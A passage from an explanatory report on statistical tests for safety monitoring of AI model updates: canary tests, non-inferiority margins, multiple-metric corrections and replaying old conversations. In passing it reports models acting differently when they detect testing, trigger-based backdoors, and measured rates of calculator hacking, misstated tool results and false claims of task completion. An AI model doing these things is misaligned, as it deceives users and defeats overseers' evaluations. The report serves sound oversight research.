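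For a 5% canary, the probability that a harmful reply came from the canary is 0.05 if nothing has changed and about 0.095 if the canary's rate of harmful replies has doubled. Each harmful reply from the canary then adds 0.644 to the score, and each one from the control group subtracts 0.049. If the canary's share of traffic grows during the test, the operator scores each harmful reply using the share at the time it occurred. This removes the false 42% rise in the earlier example of a canary that grew at the weekend.

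### When the size of the rise is unknown

Wald's test requires a specific alternative, such as a doubling, but an operator rarely knows what an update will do. A mixture test avoids this choice by averaging the evidence over many possible changes.

Statisticians often explain it with a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next harmful reply will come from the canary, at odds that are fair if the update changed nothing. In the equal-groups test above, each canary event multiplies the gambler's money by 4/3 and each control event multiplies it by 2/3, which average to 1. If the update is harmless, no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter when or how often they check. A mixture is like dividing the dollar among many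 gamblers, each betting on a different change in the rate.

If the money is spread evenly over all possible canary shares of the harm, from 0 to 1, then after *a* canary events and *b* control events the total is

2^(*a* + *b*) × *a*! × *b*! ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1)!

In the invented run, this comes to $10.71 after 14 canary events and 3 control events, so there is no alarm yet. Two more canary events in a row would raise it to about $27. However, the mixture detects a drastic regression faster than the test for a doubling does, because eight canary events in a row are enough instead of ten. Some of the mixture's money is also bet on improvements. Lindon and Malek suggest betting more on small changes if large ones are unlikely.

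This mixture test has no threshold for passing an update, so a harmless update would usually keep it running forever. The operator also needs an end date or a separate rule for accepting the update.

Vaccine regulators faced the same problem before AI companies did. The statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) to monitor vaccines after approval. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes it, the analyst finds the increase in risk that best fits the data at each look, then calculates how many times more likely the data are under that increase than under no increase. Choosing the best fit inflates this ratio, so the analyst compares it with a stricter threshold, calculated in advance for the planned length of the surveillance. According to *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance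 for the early detection of adverse events*, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project sponsored by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, first used the test on a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents, using weekly data updates from eight health plans. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied it monthly.

In a canary deployment, a single harmful reply can look like strong evidence of a regression. If the first harmful reply comes from a 5% canary, that outcome is 20 times as likely under the best-fitting explanation (all the harm comes from the canary) as under no change. Kulldorff and Silva show in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* that requiring a minimum number of events before any alarm can raise power and shorten the average time to detection, with the same false-alarm rate. Ruling out alarms based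 on very few events leaves more of the allowed false-alarm probability for later tests.

Data can also change after a look. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume they do not. In a canary, the data will change if a reviewer overturns a grader's flag two days later. The operator should score a harmful reply only after its label is final, and reviewers should work through both groups at the same speed. Otherwise, the group whose flags they confirm first will look worse.

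### Confidence sequences and the Netflix tests

An operator can use any of these methods to decide when to stop, but also wants to know how large the change is. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at one planned moment. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for every moment, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The operator can therefore check it continuously and stop when the current interval excludes zero, or when it excludes any increase large enough to matter.

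The formula that Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian used at Netflix for continuous checking gives a band about twice as wide as the standard one for a single look, at both 1,000 and 100,000 observations. Reaching the same precision therefore takes about four times as many observations.

Netflix accepted this drawback partly because it wanted to compare whole distributions. It measures, for example, the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. An update could leave the average delay unchanged but make the longest delays longer, which would mostly hurt people with slow connections. The method draws a confidence band around each group's entire distribution and reports a regression as soon as the bands separate anywhere.

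The test can also end with a pass. The developer sets a tolerance, and the test accepts the update as "close enough" once the confidence band shows that the two distributions differ by no more than that tolerance at any point. (The next section discusses how to choose a tolerance for a safety metric.) The tolerance also limits how long the test can run, because the band must eventually become narrow enough for the test to reach a result.

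In one case study, the test detected an increase in the delay after about 65 seconds, but the size of the increase remained uncertain. After 100 seconds, the 99% interval for the increase in the median delay ran from 11 to 255 milliseconds. In another case study, a fault stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11.08 seconds. Netflix's older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more because they were valid only at one planned time, although they were more sensitive for a given amount of data.

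Lindon and Malek report even faster detection at a streaming company. Their count-based test took less than a second to detect a fault that affected about 60% of devices.

### Why harmful replies take days

Netflix could decide in seconds because huge numbers of viewers press play every second, and each attempt provides useful data. A sequential test removes the wait for a planned end date, but rare events still take time to occur. The imaginary service in the previous section sends 100,000 turns a day to a 1% canary, or about 13 turns in 11 seconds. If 5 turns per 100,000 contain a harmful reply about self-harm, the canary produces one roughly every five hours.

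With Wald's test set to detect a doubling in the rate of harmful replies, this canary would need to produce at least five harmful replies before the test could trigger a rollback. On average it would need about ten, which would take about a day at the doubled rate. If the operator sets the test to detect a 20% rise instead, detection takes about three weeks on average, compared with more than five weeks for a single test with the same error rates. These figures assume a perfect grader and independent turns.

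The Netflix method would be far slower. For counts, it compares the distributions of the time between events. If the two groups are equal in size and the update doubles the rate of harmful replies, then by the method's formula it takes about 1,100 harmful replies before the bands can be expected to separate. Wald's test needs about 34. A test for any difference between two distributions has little power to detect the one difference the operator cares about. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian acknowledge that counts that accumulate slowly take longer to test and that traffic may change during the wait, and they suggest Lindon and Malek's method as an alternative.

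Data from before the update can shorten the wait for a result on some metrics. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) reports that tests at Netflix needed half as many samples on average when they adjusted for each device's earlier performance. The gain depends on how well past data predict the outcome. A device that was slow last week will probably be slow this week, but most people who receive a harmful reply have never had one before, so the gain for rare harms is likely to be small.

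### Sequential tests built for language models

Tests on language models can produce a result quickly when every reply is informative. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that gives two versions of a model the same prompts and scores each reply from 0 to 1 on a trait such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the two versions differ, and is used to bet on the next scores. The test reports a change when the winnings reach 20 times the initial stake.

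The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. In a translation test, it distinguished two different models in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. Users can set a tolerance for this test too. One tolerance the researchers tried was the difference between a model's outputs under different sampling parameters, which control how randomly it picks words.

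This is an efficient check before release, but a live canary can't use it in this form because each user sees only one model's answer. The toxicity prompts also came from a collection meant to provoke toxic text. Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed to catch highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that appears only with a particular trigger. With a few thousand ordinary prompts, it would have almost as much trouble finding a harm that occurs in a few turns per 100,000.

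When expert labelling is the bottleneck, testers often choose each case based on the last result. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, allow this by running two bets at once, one that the model fails on some sizeable group of cases and one that the auditor's search will not find such a group. They sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. If the search is weak, though, a pass shows only that this audit found nothing. An operator could use such an audit to investigate a suspicious pattern in the canary, but not to estimate how often a harm occurs in ordinary traffic, because the auditor picks difficult cases.

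*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses monitoring after a full release, when there is no control group left. Its monitor compares new data with a fixed sample from before any change and keeps updating its estimate of what has changed. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, it detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed estimate. Samples of 30 earlier items were enough to control false alarms, but 30 replies would be too few to show anything about a harm that occurs five times in 100,000.

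The guarantee differs from a canary's because a monitor that runs forever will eventually give a false alarm. The operator instead controls the average time until that happens. To average at most one false alarm per 100,000 items, the operator sets the alarm at 100,000 times the initial stake instead of 20 times. As in any before/after comparison, a genuine alarm may also come from a change in what users ask.

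## What should count as passing when there are many metrics and many updates?

The common rule of releasing an update if the canary shows no significant regression makes weak tests easier to pass, because a canary that collects little data rarely detects a regression. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harassing replies from 56 to 112 per 100,000 turns, and the control group is large enough to establish the old rate. An exact test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% misses the doubling about 81% of the time with 2,000 canary turns, but less than 1% of the time with 50,000.

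Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data were too few or too variable to reveal one. A rule that releases the update after any non-significant result doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Testing for non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The operator first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in the rate of harm it will tolerate, and then calculates a confidence interval for the change in that rate. The update passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. With a 90% interval, an update that is worse by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing.

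Suppose a 5% canary produces 60 harassing replies in 100,000 turns, and the control group produces 1,064 in 1.9 million, or 56 per 100,000. The operator will tolerate a 20% rise over the control rate, which is 11.2 more per 100,000. The observed rise is 4 per 100,000 with a standard error of about 7.9, so the interval is 4 ± 1.645 × 7.9, or −9 to +17. The update passes under the common rule because the interval includes zero, but it fails the non-inferiority test because a rise of 17 per 100,000, or 30%, is above the operator's limit.

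With four times as much traffic and the same observed rates, the update would pass both. The table adds two invented results to show the other combinations.

| 90% interval for the change, per 100,000 turns | Significant regression? | Non-inferior? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 to +17 | No | No | Inconclusive |
| −2.5 to +10.5 | No | Yes | Any worsening is tolerable |
| +1 to +9 | Yes | Yes | Worse, but tolerably so |
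| +13 to +29 | Yes | No | Intolerably worse |

The old model stays in place whether the result is inconclusive or intolerable. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends recording the two results separately because they have different implications for later development. An inconclusive update may only need more data, which the operator can collect if it planned to do so in advance or uses a sequential test.

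Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated both rules in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. When an update's damage exceeded the tolerance by a tenth, the common rule released it in 92.7% of trials and an exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.9%. An excess this small is hard for any test to detect.

The non-inferiority test has the opposite weakness of blocking good updates when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of it on small networks that read handwritten digits. The test rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy, because there were only about 36 test examples per digit.

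### Choosing the margin

*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* summarises two principles that drug regulators use to set a margin. The new drug should keep a set share of the standard drug's benefit, typically at least half, and the loss should not exceed the smallest difference that matters clinically. The narrower of the two limits applies. The paper also notes that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

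An AI company has the same incentive. One safeguard is to convert the margin into a number of replies. If unsafe replies about self-harm occur in 5 of every 100,000 turns on the imaginary service with 10 million turns a day, a 20% margin, which sounds modest, permits 100 more of them every day after full release.

If an update changes nothing, a 1% canary on that service needs about 3.1 million turns, or a month, to have an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin quadruples the number of turns needed. An update that cuts the rate by 10% needs only about 1.25 million turns for the same chance.

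Relative margins become impractical for the rarest harms. At extremist content's rate of 0.8 per 100,000, a 20% margin would take more than six months to test. An absolute margin of 5 per 100,000 would require only about 80,000 turns, but it would also have allowed the nearly sixfold rise, to 4.6 per 100,000, that Williams and colleagues measured under GPT-5.4.

Anything that makes the two groups look alike makes a bad update more likely to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. A canary has the same problem if a routing fault sends some of its requests to the old model.

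A grader's false positives can do even more damage. In the earlier example, the true rate doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, but the flagged rate rose by only 8%, from 109 to 118. That doubling would pass under a 20% margin on the flagged rate. To hold the true rate to a 20% margin, the operator could let the flagged rate rise by only 1.8 per 100,000, or less than 2%. Counting only flags that people have confirmed avoids most of this problem.

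A grader that favours the new version is even worse. Lonkar simulated such a grader in 3,000 series of ten updates each, and an uncorrected test accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of them. A test that estimated the grader's bias from separate samples accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 samples per measurement it also rejected about a third of the good ones.

### Many metrics

If an operator tests 20 independent metrics for regressions, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless update has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of setting off at least one alarm.

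The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests is allowed a rate of 0.25%. This keeps the overall rate below 5%, but a test that would have caught a particular regression 80% of the time now catches it only 37% of the time. Getting back to 80% takes about 2.2 times as much traffic.

Williams and colleagues used this correction to allow for ten new kinds of misbehaviour in their audit, which raised the lowest rate they could rule out from about 2.2 to 2.9 per 100,000. The correction also works for correlated metrics, but it is then stricter than necessary. If hate and harassment tend to rise and fall together by chance, testing both doesn't double the risk of a false alarm.

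A looser approach controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. For 20 metrics, the Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20 and so on. It flags every metric up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03. Their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the method flags three metrics, whereas Bonferroni flags only one.

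A longer list of flags makes no difference to an automatic rollback, because a single alarm triggers it. The list is useful to the engineers who investigate afterwards, provided they accept that about one flag in twenty may be false.

Tracking fewer metrics reduces the need to correct for multiple comparisons. Google suggests ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and using perhaps no more than a dozen. For safety, the ranking should also reflect the severity of the problem, because a user misled by the model may not notice anything wrong.

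### Different release rules need different corrections

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules behind Spotify's release decisions. It shows that the right correction for testing multiple metrics depends on how the operator combines their results.

If operators roll back an update when any metric shows a regression, every extra metric raises the chance of a false alarm on a harmless update. They therefore have to lower the false-alarm rate of each test.

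That correction is unnecessary if the operator releases an update only when it passes a non-inferiority test on every metric. A harmful update would have to pass the test on the metric it damaged, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so, however many other tests there are. But a harmless update is more likely to fail at least one test as tests are added. With ten independent tests at 80% power, it passes them all only 11% of the time, and with twenty, only 1%. The operator therefore has to raise the power of each test.

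| Release rule | Correction for 20 metrics | Traffic needed, compared with one metric |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back if any metric shows a regression | False-alarm rate of 0.25% per test | 2.2 times |
| Release only if all metrics are non-inferior | Power of 99% per test | 2.6 times |

If the operator corrects the false-alarm rates but cannot get more traffic, the any-metric rule misses more regressions. With too little traffic, the all-metrics rule holds back more good updates, which is the safer failure. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of an update that harmed one of 32 groups of test cases, the any-metric rule with corrected false-alarm rates released the update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the all-metrics non-inferiority rule.

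Spotify combines the two approaches. It releases a change if at least one target metric has improved, all "guardrail" metrics are non-inferior, no metric is significantly worse and the experiment passes its quality checks. In a simulation with independent metrics, only 32% of good changes passed this rule when the design corrected just the false-alarm rates. When the design also included the power correction, 86% passed, against a target of 80%.

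Schultzberg and colleagues concede that finding a metric "not significantly worse" does not show that it is safe. Spotify accepts this for some metrics so that staff don't have to choose a non-inferiority margin for each one. Schultzberg and colleagues also test guardrail metrics for any significant worsening, in case the margins are too wide. An AI company could similarly require non-inferiority for a few serious harms and watch the rest for large regressions.

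The all-metrics rule does need a correction if a developer tests several candidate versions and releases any that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates, each just beyond the tolerance. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials without a correction, and in 3.0% when they divided the error rate by the number of candidates.

### Small losses that add up

A margin permits some worsening, and the next canary normally uses the slightly worse model as its control. If ten updates in a row each raise the rate of a harm by 5%, the rate rises by 63% in total (1.05¹⁰ − 1), even though a test with a 20% margin is designed to pass each update.

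Graphic violence in ChatGPT's replies may be an example. Williams and colleagues measured 7.7 cases per 100,000 turns under GPT-5, then 11.3, 11.4 and 13.7 under the next three models they studied. None of the three steps exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but the total rise of 78% is about 2.5 standard errors. The evidence is weak, because the rates come from different months and the total rise would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine categories. Rates can also drift down, and the rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 31.0 to 11.4.

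Comparing a model only with its predecessor can make a bad rate look good. The harassment rate fell from 70.4 per 100,000 under GPT-5.1 to 56.0 under GPT-5.2, but it had been 32.0 under GPT-5.

Medical researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. A drug that is slightly worse than the standard treatment becomes the new standard, and the next drug only has to match it. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original trials against a placebo.

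Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. US regulators had proposed letting manufacturers release changes under a procedure agreed in advance, and the researchers simulated several such procedures for software that classified patients. The margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

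In one simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures switching roles each time. In another, the versions first improved and then alternated between decline and improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last version that each procedure approved.

| New version compared with | Small repeated losses (start: 0.788) | Improvement, then ups and downs (start: 0.697) |
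|---|---|---|
| Last approved version only | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| First version only | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| All approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing only with the last version let the losses accumulate, and comparing only with the first allowed later gains to be lost. Comparing with every approved version prevented both problems but was slower to approve large improvements. When each version was much better than the last, this method's average sensitivity over the period was 0.753, compared with 0.771 when comparing only with the last version.

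These results assume that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the error guarantees of such procedures fail when the data change over time. A chatbot operator would have to keep a small group of users on the old model, as a second control group alongside the current one, instead of relying on old measurements.

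No company can run an old model forever, so Lonkar proposes a "bridge test", a non-inferiority test between the old reference and its replacement. Suppose a harm originally occurred at a rate of 10 per 100,000, each update may be at most 2 per 100,000 above the current reference, and three bridge tests each allow an increase of 0.5. The rate can then be at most 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 per 100,000 above the original. This limit holds only if every test result is correct and the metric and the mix of traffic stay the same.

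A check that takes fewer resources is to keep a running total of the estimated changes, including those from canaries that passed. If each canary measures the change with a standard error of about 8%, a one-sided test on the total would detect ten consecutive rises of 5% about 60% of the time. The total will tend to be too low, because updates that by luck looked better than they were are more likely to pass.

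Mistaken passes also accumulate. If an operator tests one unacceptable update a month and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes within a year. Lonkar divides a fixed error rate over an endless series of tests, giving each test a share inversely proportional to the square of its number in the series. With a total of 5% and one metric, the first test gets 3% and the tenth gets 0.03%, so the tenth needs about three times as much traffic as a test at 5%. Feng and colleagues avoid this increase in traffic by limiting errors only within a recent window.

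The standard for passing can also drift. Google advises teams to re-evaluate what counts as acceptable behaviour as a service evolves, but if teams base each new limit on the current rate, they build earlier losses into the standard. This can happen automatically in Google's Canary Analysis Service, where repeated retries of a dangerous release can cause the system to learn the fault as normal behaviour. An operator can prevent this by excluding safety metrics from the learning.

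### What each mistake costs

The usual error rates of 5% for false alarms and 20% for missed regressions are conventions. A false alarm delays an update, whereas a missed regression reaches every user, so an operator can choose the rates by comparing the two costs. If *h* is the share of updates that are harmful, *D* the cost of a delay and *M* the cost of a missed regression, then

average cost per update = (1 − *h*) × α × *D* + *h* × β × *M*

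Suppose one update in ten is harmful and a missed regression is 20 times as bad as a delay. The table shows the trade-off for a single metric and a fixed amount of traffic.

| False-alarm rate (α) | Missed regressions (β) | Average cost, in delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 0.88 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 18% | 6% | 0.28 |
| 40% | 1% | 0.39 |

The best false-alarm rate here is about 18%. The conventional 5% would be best only if a missed regression were about 3.3 times as bad as a delay, and that ratio seems far too low when the regression is dangerous advice to suicidal users.

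Delaying an update can also harm users, because they keep using the old model with its faults. Hateful replies more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but replies that assisted violent wrongdoing fell by 36%. Holding back GPT-5.4 because of the hateful replies would also have held back the improvement on violent wrongdoing. A rule that every metric must pass doesn't allow for such trade-offs, so someone has to decide whether an exception is justified.

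False alarms also make engineers trust alarms less. In the example, about 36% of alarms are false when the false-alarm rate is 5%, and about 63% are false when it is 18%. If engineers responded to the extra false alarms by overriding one alarm in five, the more sensitive test would stop only 75% of harmful updates, compared with 80% for the ordinary test with no overrides. If 20 independent metrics each had an 18% false-alarm rate, 98% of harmless updates would set off at least one alarm.

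So it makes most sense to use a sensitive threshold for a few severe harms and require stronger evidence for the many minor ones. The operator can also make false alarms less disruptive. A weak signal could stop the canary from growing while reviewers read the flagged replies, and only a strong one would trigger an automatic rollback. A false alarm would then cause a shorter delay, which justifies a more sensitive alarm.

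## Can replayed conversations and targeted sampling detect changes that a small canary cannot?

A 1% canary on the imaginary service would need 47 days to detect a 20% rise in unsafe replies about self-harm, and real people would receive the extra unsafe replies. A developer can collect much of the same evidence before release by having the new model answer old conversations. No user sees these replies, and the developer can generate as many as it can grade. The evidence is then limited mainly by how closely the replay matches the live service, rather than by sample size.

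### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe OpenAI's version of this method, deployment simulation, in five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the opening) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, under conditions as close to the live service as possible.
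3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the list of categories and the grader's instructions, then grade the replies. The rate in each category is the forecast for the live service.
5. If the company releases the model, grade its live replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Starting tests with the openings of real conversations also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, which matters because some models behave differently when they notice. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real traffic and tests, the model labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of the simulated ones and almost all of the conventional test material.

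### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million live conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, using 20 categories of misbehaviour. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised these after the release because they had improved the simulation, but no one on the team had yet looked at the live results.

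Rates of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%). Three of that test's six misses were ties on extremism, where its prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the models. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the simulation's 92% runs from 64% to nearly 100%. With misaligned actions included, the simulation predicted the right direction for about 84% of changes this large.

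Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The high correlation partly reflects the wide range of rates, from below 1 to several hundred per 100,000 turns. Any forecast that predicted high rates for common behaviours and low rates for rare ones would correlate strongly with the results.

In a harder test, the simulation for GPT-5.4 did not predict better overall than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern suits a safety check, which mainly needs to catch large changes, but the developer does not know beforehand which categories will change.

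The simulation did beat forecasts based on the hard prompts, with a p-value of 0.047. However, after seeing the live results, the team found a mistake in how it had calculated those forecasts, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.006. Williams and colleagues therefore say that this result should not count as confirmatory.

Some individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were remarkably close, and others were badly wrong. All rates in the table are per 100,000 turns.

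| Category | Measured, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Measured, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assistance with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Rates in five of the 20 categories at least doubled under GPT-5.4. For two of those five, calculator hacking and emotional dependence, the forecasts were below the rates before the update, so they wrongly predicted an improvement.

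To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. The simulated rates should then have matched the live ones, so any gap came from the replay conditions or from chance. The replay conditions explained most of the largest errors. Without their effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the live service. But when OpenAI later ran the same check on GPT-5.5, the simulated and live rates still differed by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation in the meantime.

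Outside researchers can run a weaker version with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The replay identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### New kinds of misbehaviour

The search for unknown problems has the limit described earlier, 2.86 cases per 100,000 replies (about 0.003%). At that rate, 700,000 replies contain 20 cases on average. The chance that they contain fewer than the required ten is 0.5%, which is the permitted 5% divided among ten possible new behaviours.

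The 700,000 replies were live, and the team searched them after GPT-5.4's release. Under the same assumptions, a search of 200,000 simulated replies could rule out only new behaviours that occur at least 10 times per 100,000. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. A retrospective test on a simulation of GPT-5.1 showed that the method would have found calculator hacking before release, but that is one success with a fairly common behaviour.

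### Giving both models the same openings

Each user in a canary talks to only one of the models, but a replay can give both models the same openings, which removes the noise from one group happening to ask riskier questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, analyse such paired data with McNemar's test (1947).

The test uses only the openings where one model's reply is harmful and the other's is harmless, because the rest give no information about which model is worse. If the update changed nothing, each model is equally likely to have given the harmful reply. Suppose the models differ on 30 openings, and the new model gives the harmful reply on 21 of them. With equal chances, the new model would give 21 or more of the 30 harmful replies 2.1% of the time.

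Pairing reduces the required sample more when the models disagree less often. In Kübler and colleagues' example, two models each answer half of the questions correctly but differ on only 10% of them. With *N* questions, the variance of the difference in accuracy is 0.10/*N* if both models answer the same questions and 0.50/*N* if they answer separate ones, so pairing cuts the required sample to a fifth. In their experiments, they could use the test to attribute accuracy losses as small as 0.3% to a real decline.

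For a rare harm, the formula from the section on sample sizes still applies, with the share of openings on which the models differ in place of the sum of the two rates. For a rise from 5 to 6 per 100,000, the requirement is:

| Share of the old model's harmful openings where the new model also gives a harmful reply | Openings needed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 million |
| Half | 4.7 million |
| 80% | 2.4 million |

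The overlap may well be small, because even the same model might not repeat a harmful reply on a second run. Generating several replies to each risky opening helps.

Comparing the new model's simulated replies with the old model's recorded ones saves money, but it brings the simulation's errors into the comparison. For harassment, GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5 per 100,000, which is 35% below GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0. But GPT-5.2's simulated rate was only 37.6, so a fair comparison, between the two simulated rates, suggests almost no change. In live traffic, the rate rose by 13%.

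OpenAI compared two simulations when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-5.5 in 2026. The changes that seemed significant included a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty and a fall of about 30% in false claims to have completed a task. OpenAI used Fisher's exact test with a threshold of 10% and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so if 20 categories had not changed, it could expect up to two false findings. The test also treats the two sets of replies as independent, so the shared conversation openings do not make it more sensitive.

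### Using each person's earlier conversations

A live canary can't run the same conversation through both models, but it can use each user's past results to reduce variance. The analyst adjusts each user's result during the canary by subtracting a multiple of how far that user was above or below average beforehand. If past and present results have a correlation of ρ, the best multiple removes a fraction ρ² of the variance. A correlation of about 0.71 therefore halves the sample needed.

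For a rare harm, ρ depends on how strongly turns from the same user are correlated. Suppose each user sends 35 messages in the week before the canary and 35 during it. If any two turns from one user have a correlation of 0.01, the user's two weekly rates have a correlation of 0.26, and the adjustment removes only 7% of the variance. If the correlation between turns is 0.1, the adjustment removes 63%, but much of that only offsets the design effect, which is 4.4 before the adjustment and about 1.6 after it.

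The number of times each user raised sensitive subjects might predict harm better than the number of harmful replies they received, because far more users have raised such subjects than have received a harmful reply. The data used for the adjustment has to come from before the canary, or the adjustment may remove part of the harm that the canary is meant to detect. The adjustment doesn't help with new accounts, because they have no history.

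### Grading the conversations where harm is likely

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping test questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree, since they lengthen the test without adding information. This let them cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the useful questions. Nearly every opening in ordinary chat traffic is similarly unlikely to produce a disagreement. For example, a request for a pasta recipe will almost never lead either model to give unsafe advice about self-harm.

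In targeted sampling, a cheap classifier picks out risky requests and the expensive grader concentrates on the replies to them. Suppose that 1% of traffic holds 80% of the harm, and that the overall rate is 5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns. The rate within the risky 1% is then 0.8 × 5 ÷ 0.01 = 400 per 100,000. If an update raises it by 20%, to 480, the sample-size formula gives

7.85 × (0.0040 + 0.0048) ÷ 0.0008² ≈ 108,000

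graded turns per group, compared with 8.6 million for a random sample. But only one turn in a hundred is risky, so about 10.8 million turns must pass through each group to supply them.

| Method | Turns graded per model | Live turns needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Canary, random sample | 8.6 million | 8.6 million |
| Canary, risky requests only | 108,000 | 10.8 million |
| Replay, risky requests only | 108,000 | None |

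Live targeting therefore reduces grading but not users' exposure to the new model. It also makes the canary slower, because it leaves out the 20% of harm that occurs outside the targeted conversations. If the operator uses the whole control group, the imaginary 1% canary needs 59 days with targeting and 47 without it. A replay reduces both grading and exposure, because the 10.8 million conversation openings are already in the logs. The classifier screens them once, and both models answer the same 108,000 selected openings.

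This calculation assumes that the update raises harm among risky requests as much as elsewhere. If it caused harm only in conversations that looked innocent, the test would miss it completely. To estimate the overall rate, the operator has to sample both kinds of traffic and weight each by its share:

overall rate = 0.01 × rate among risky requests + 0.99 × rate among other requests

Suppose the grader checks 108,000 replies to risky requests and 108,000 replies to other requests, and finds 432 harmful replies in the first group and one in the second. The estimated overall rate is 4.9 harmful replies per 100,000. The one harmful reply in the second group has as much weight as 99 in the first, so the estimate would be 4.0 without it and 6.8 with two more like it.

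Because of these large weights, detecting a 20% rise in the overall rate takes about 2.5 million graded turns per group, even with the best split between risky and ordinary requests, which is five-sixths ordinary. That is still less than a third of the number needed with random sampling. An operator gets the 80-fold saving only by testing the risky requests alone.

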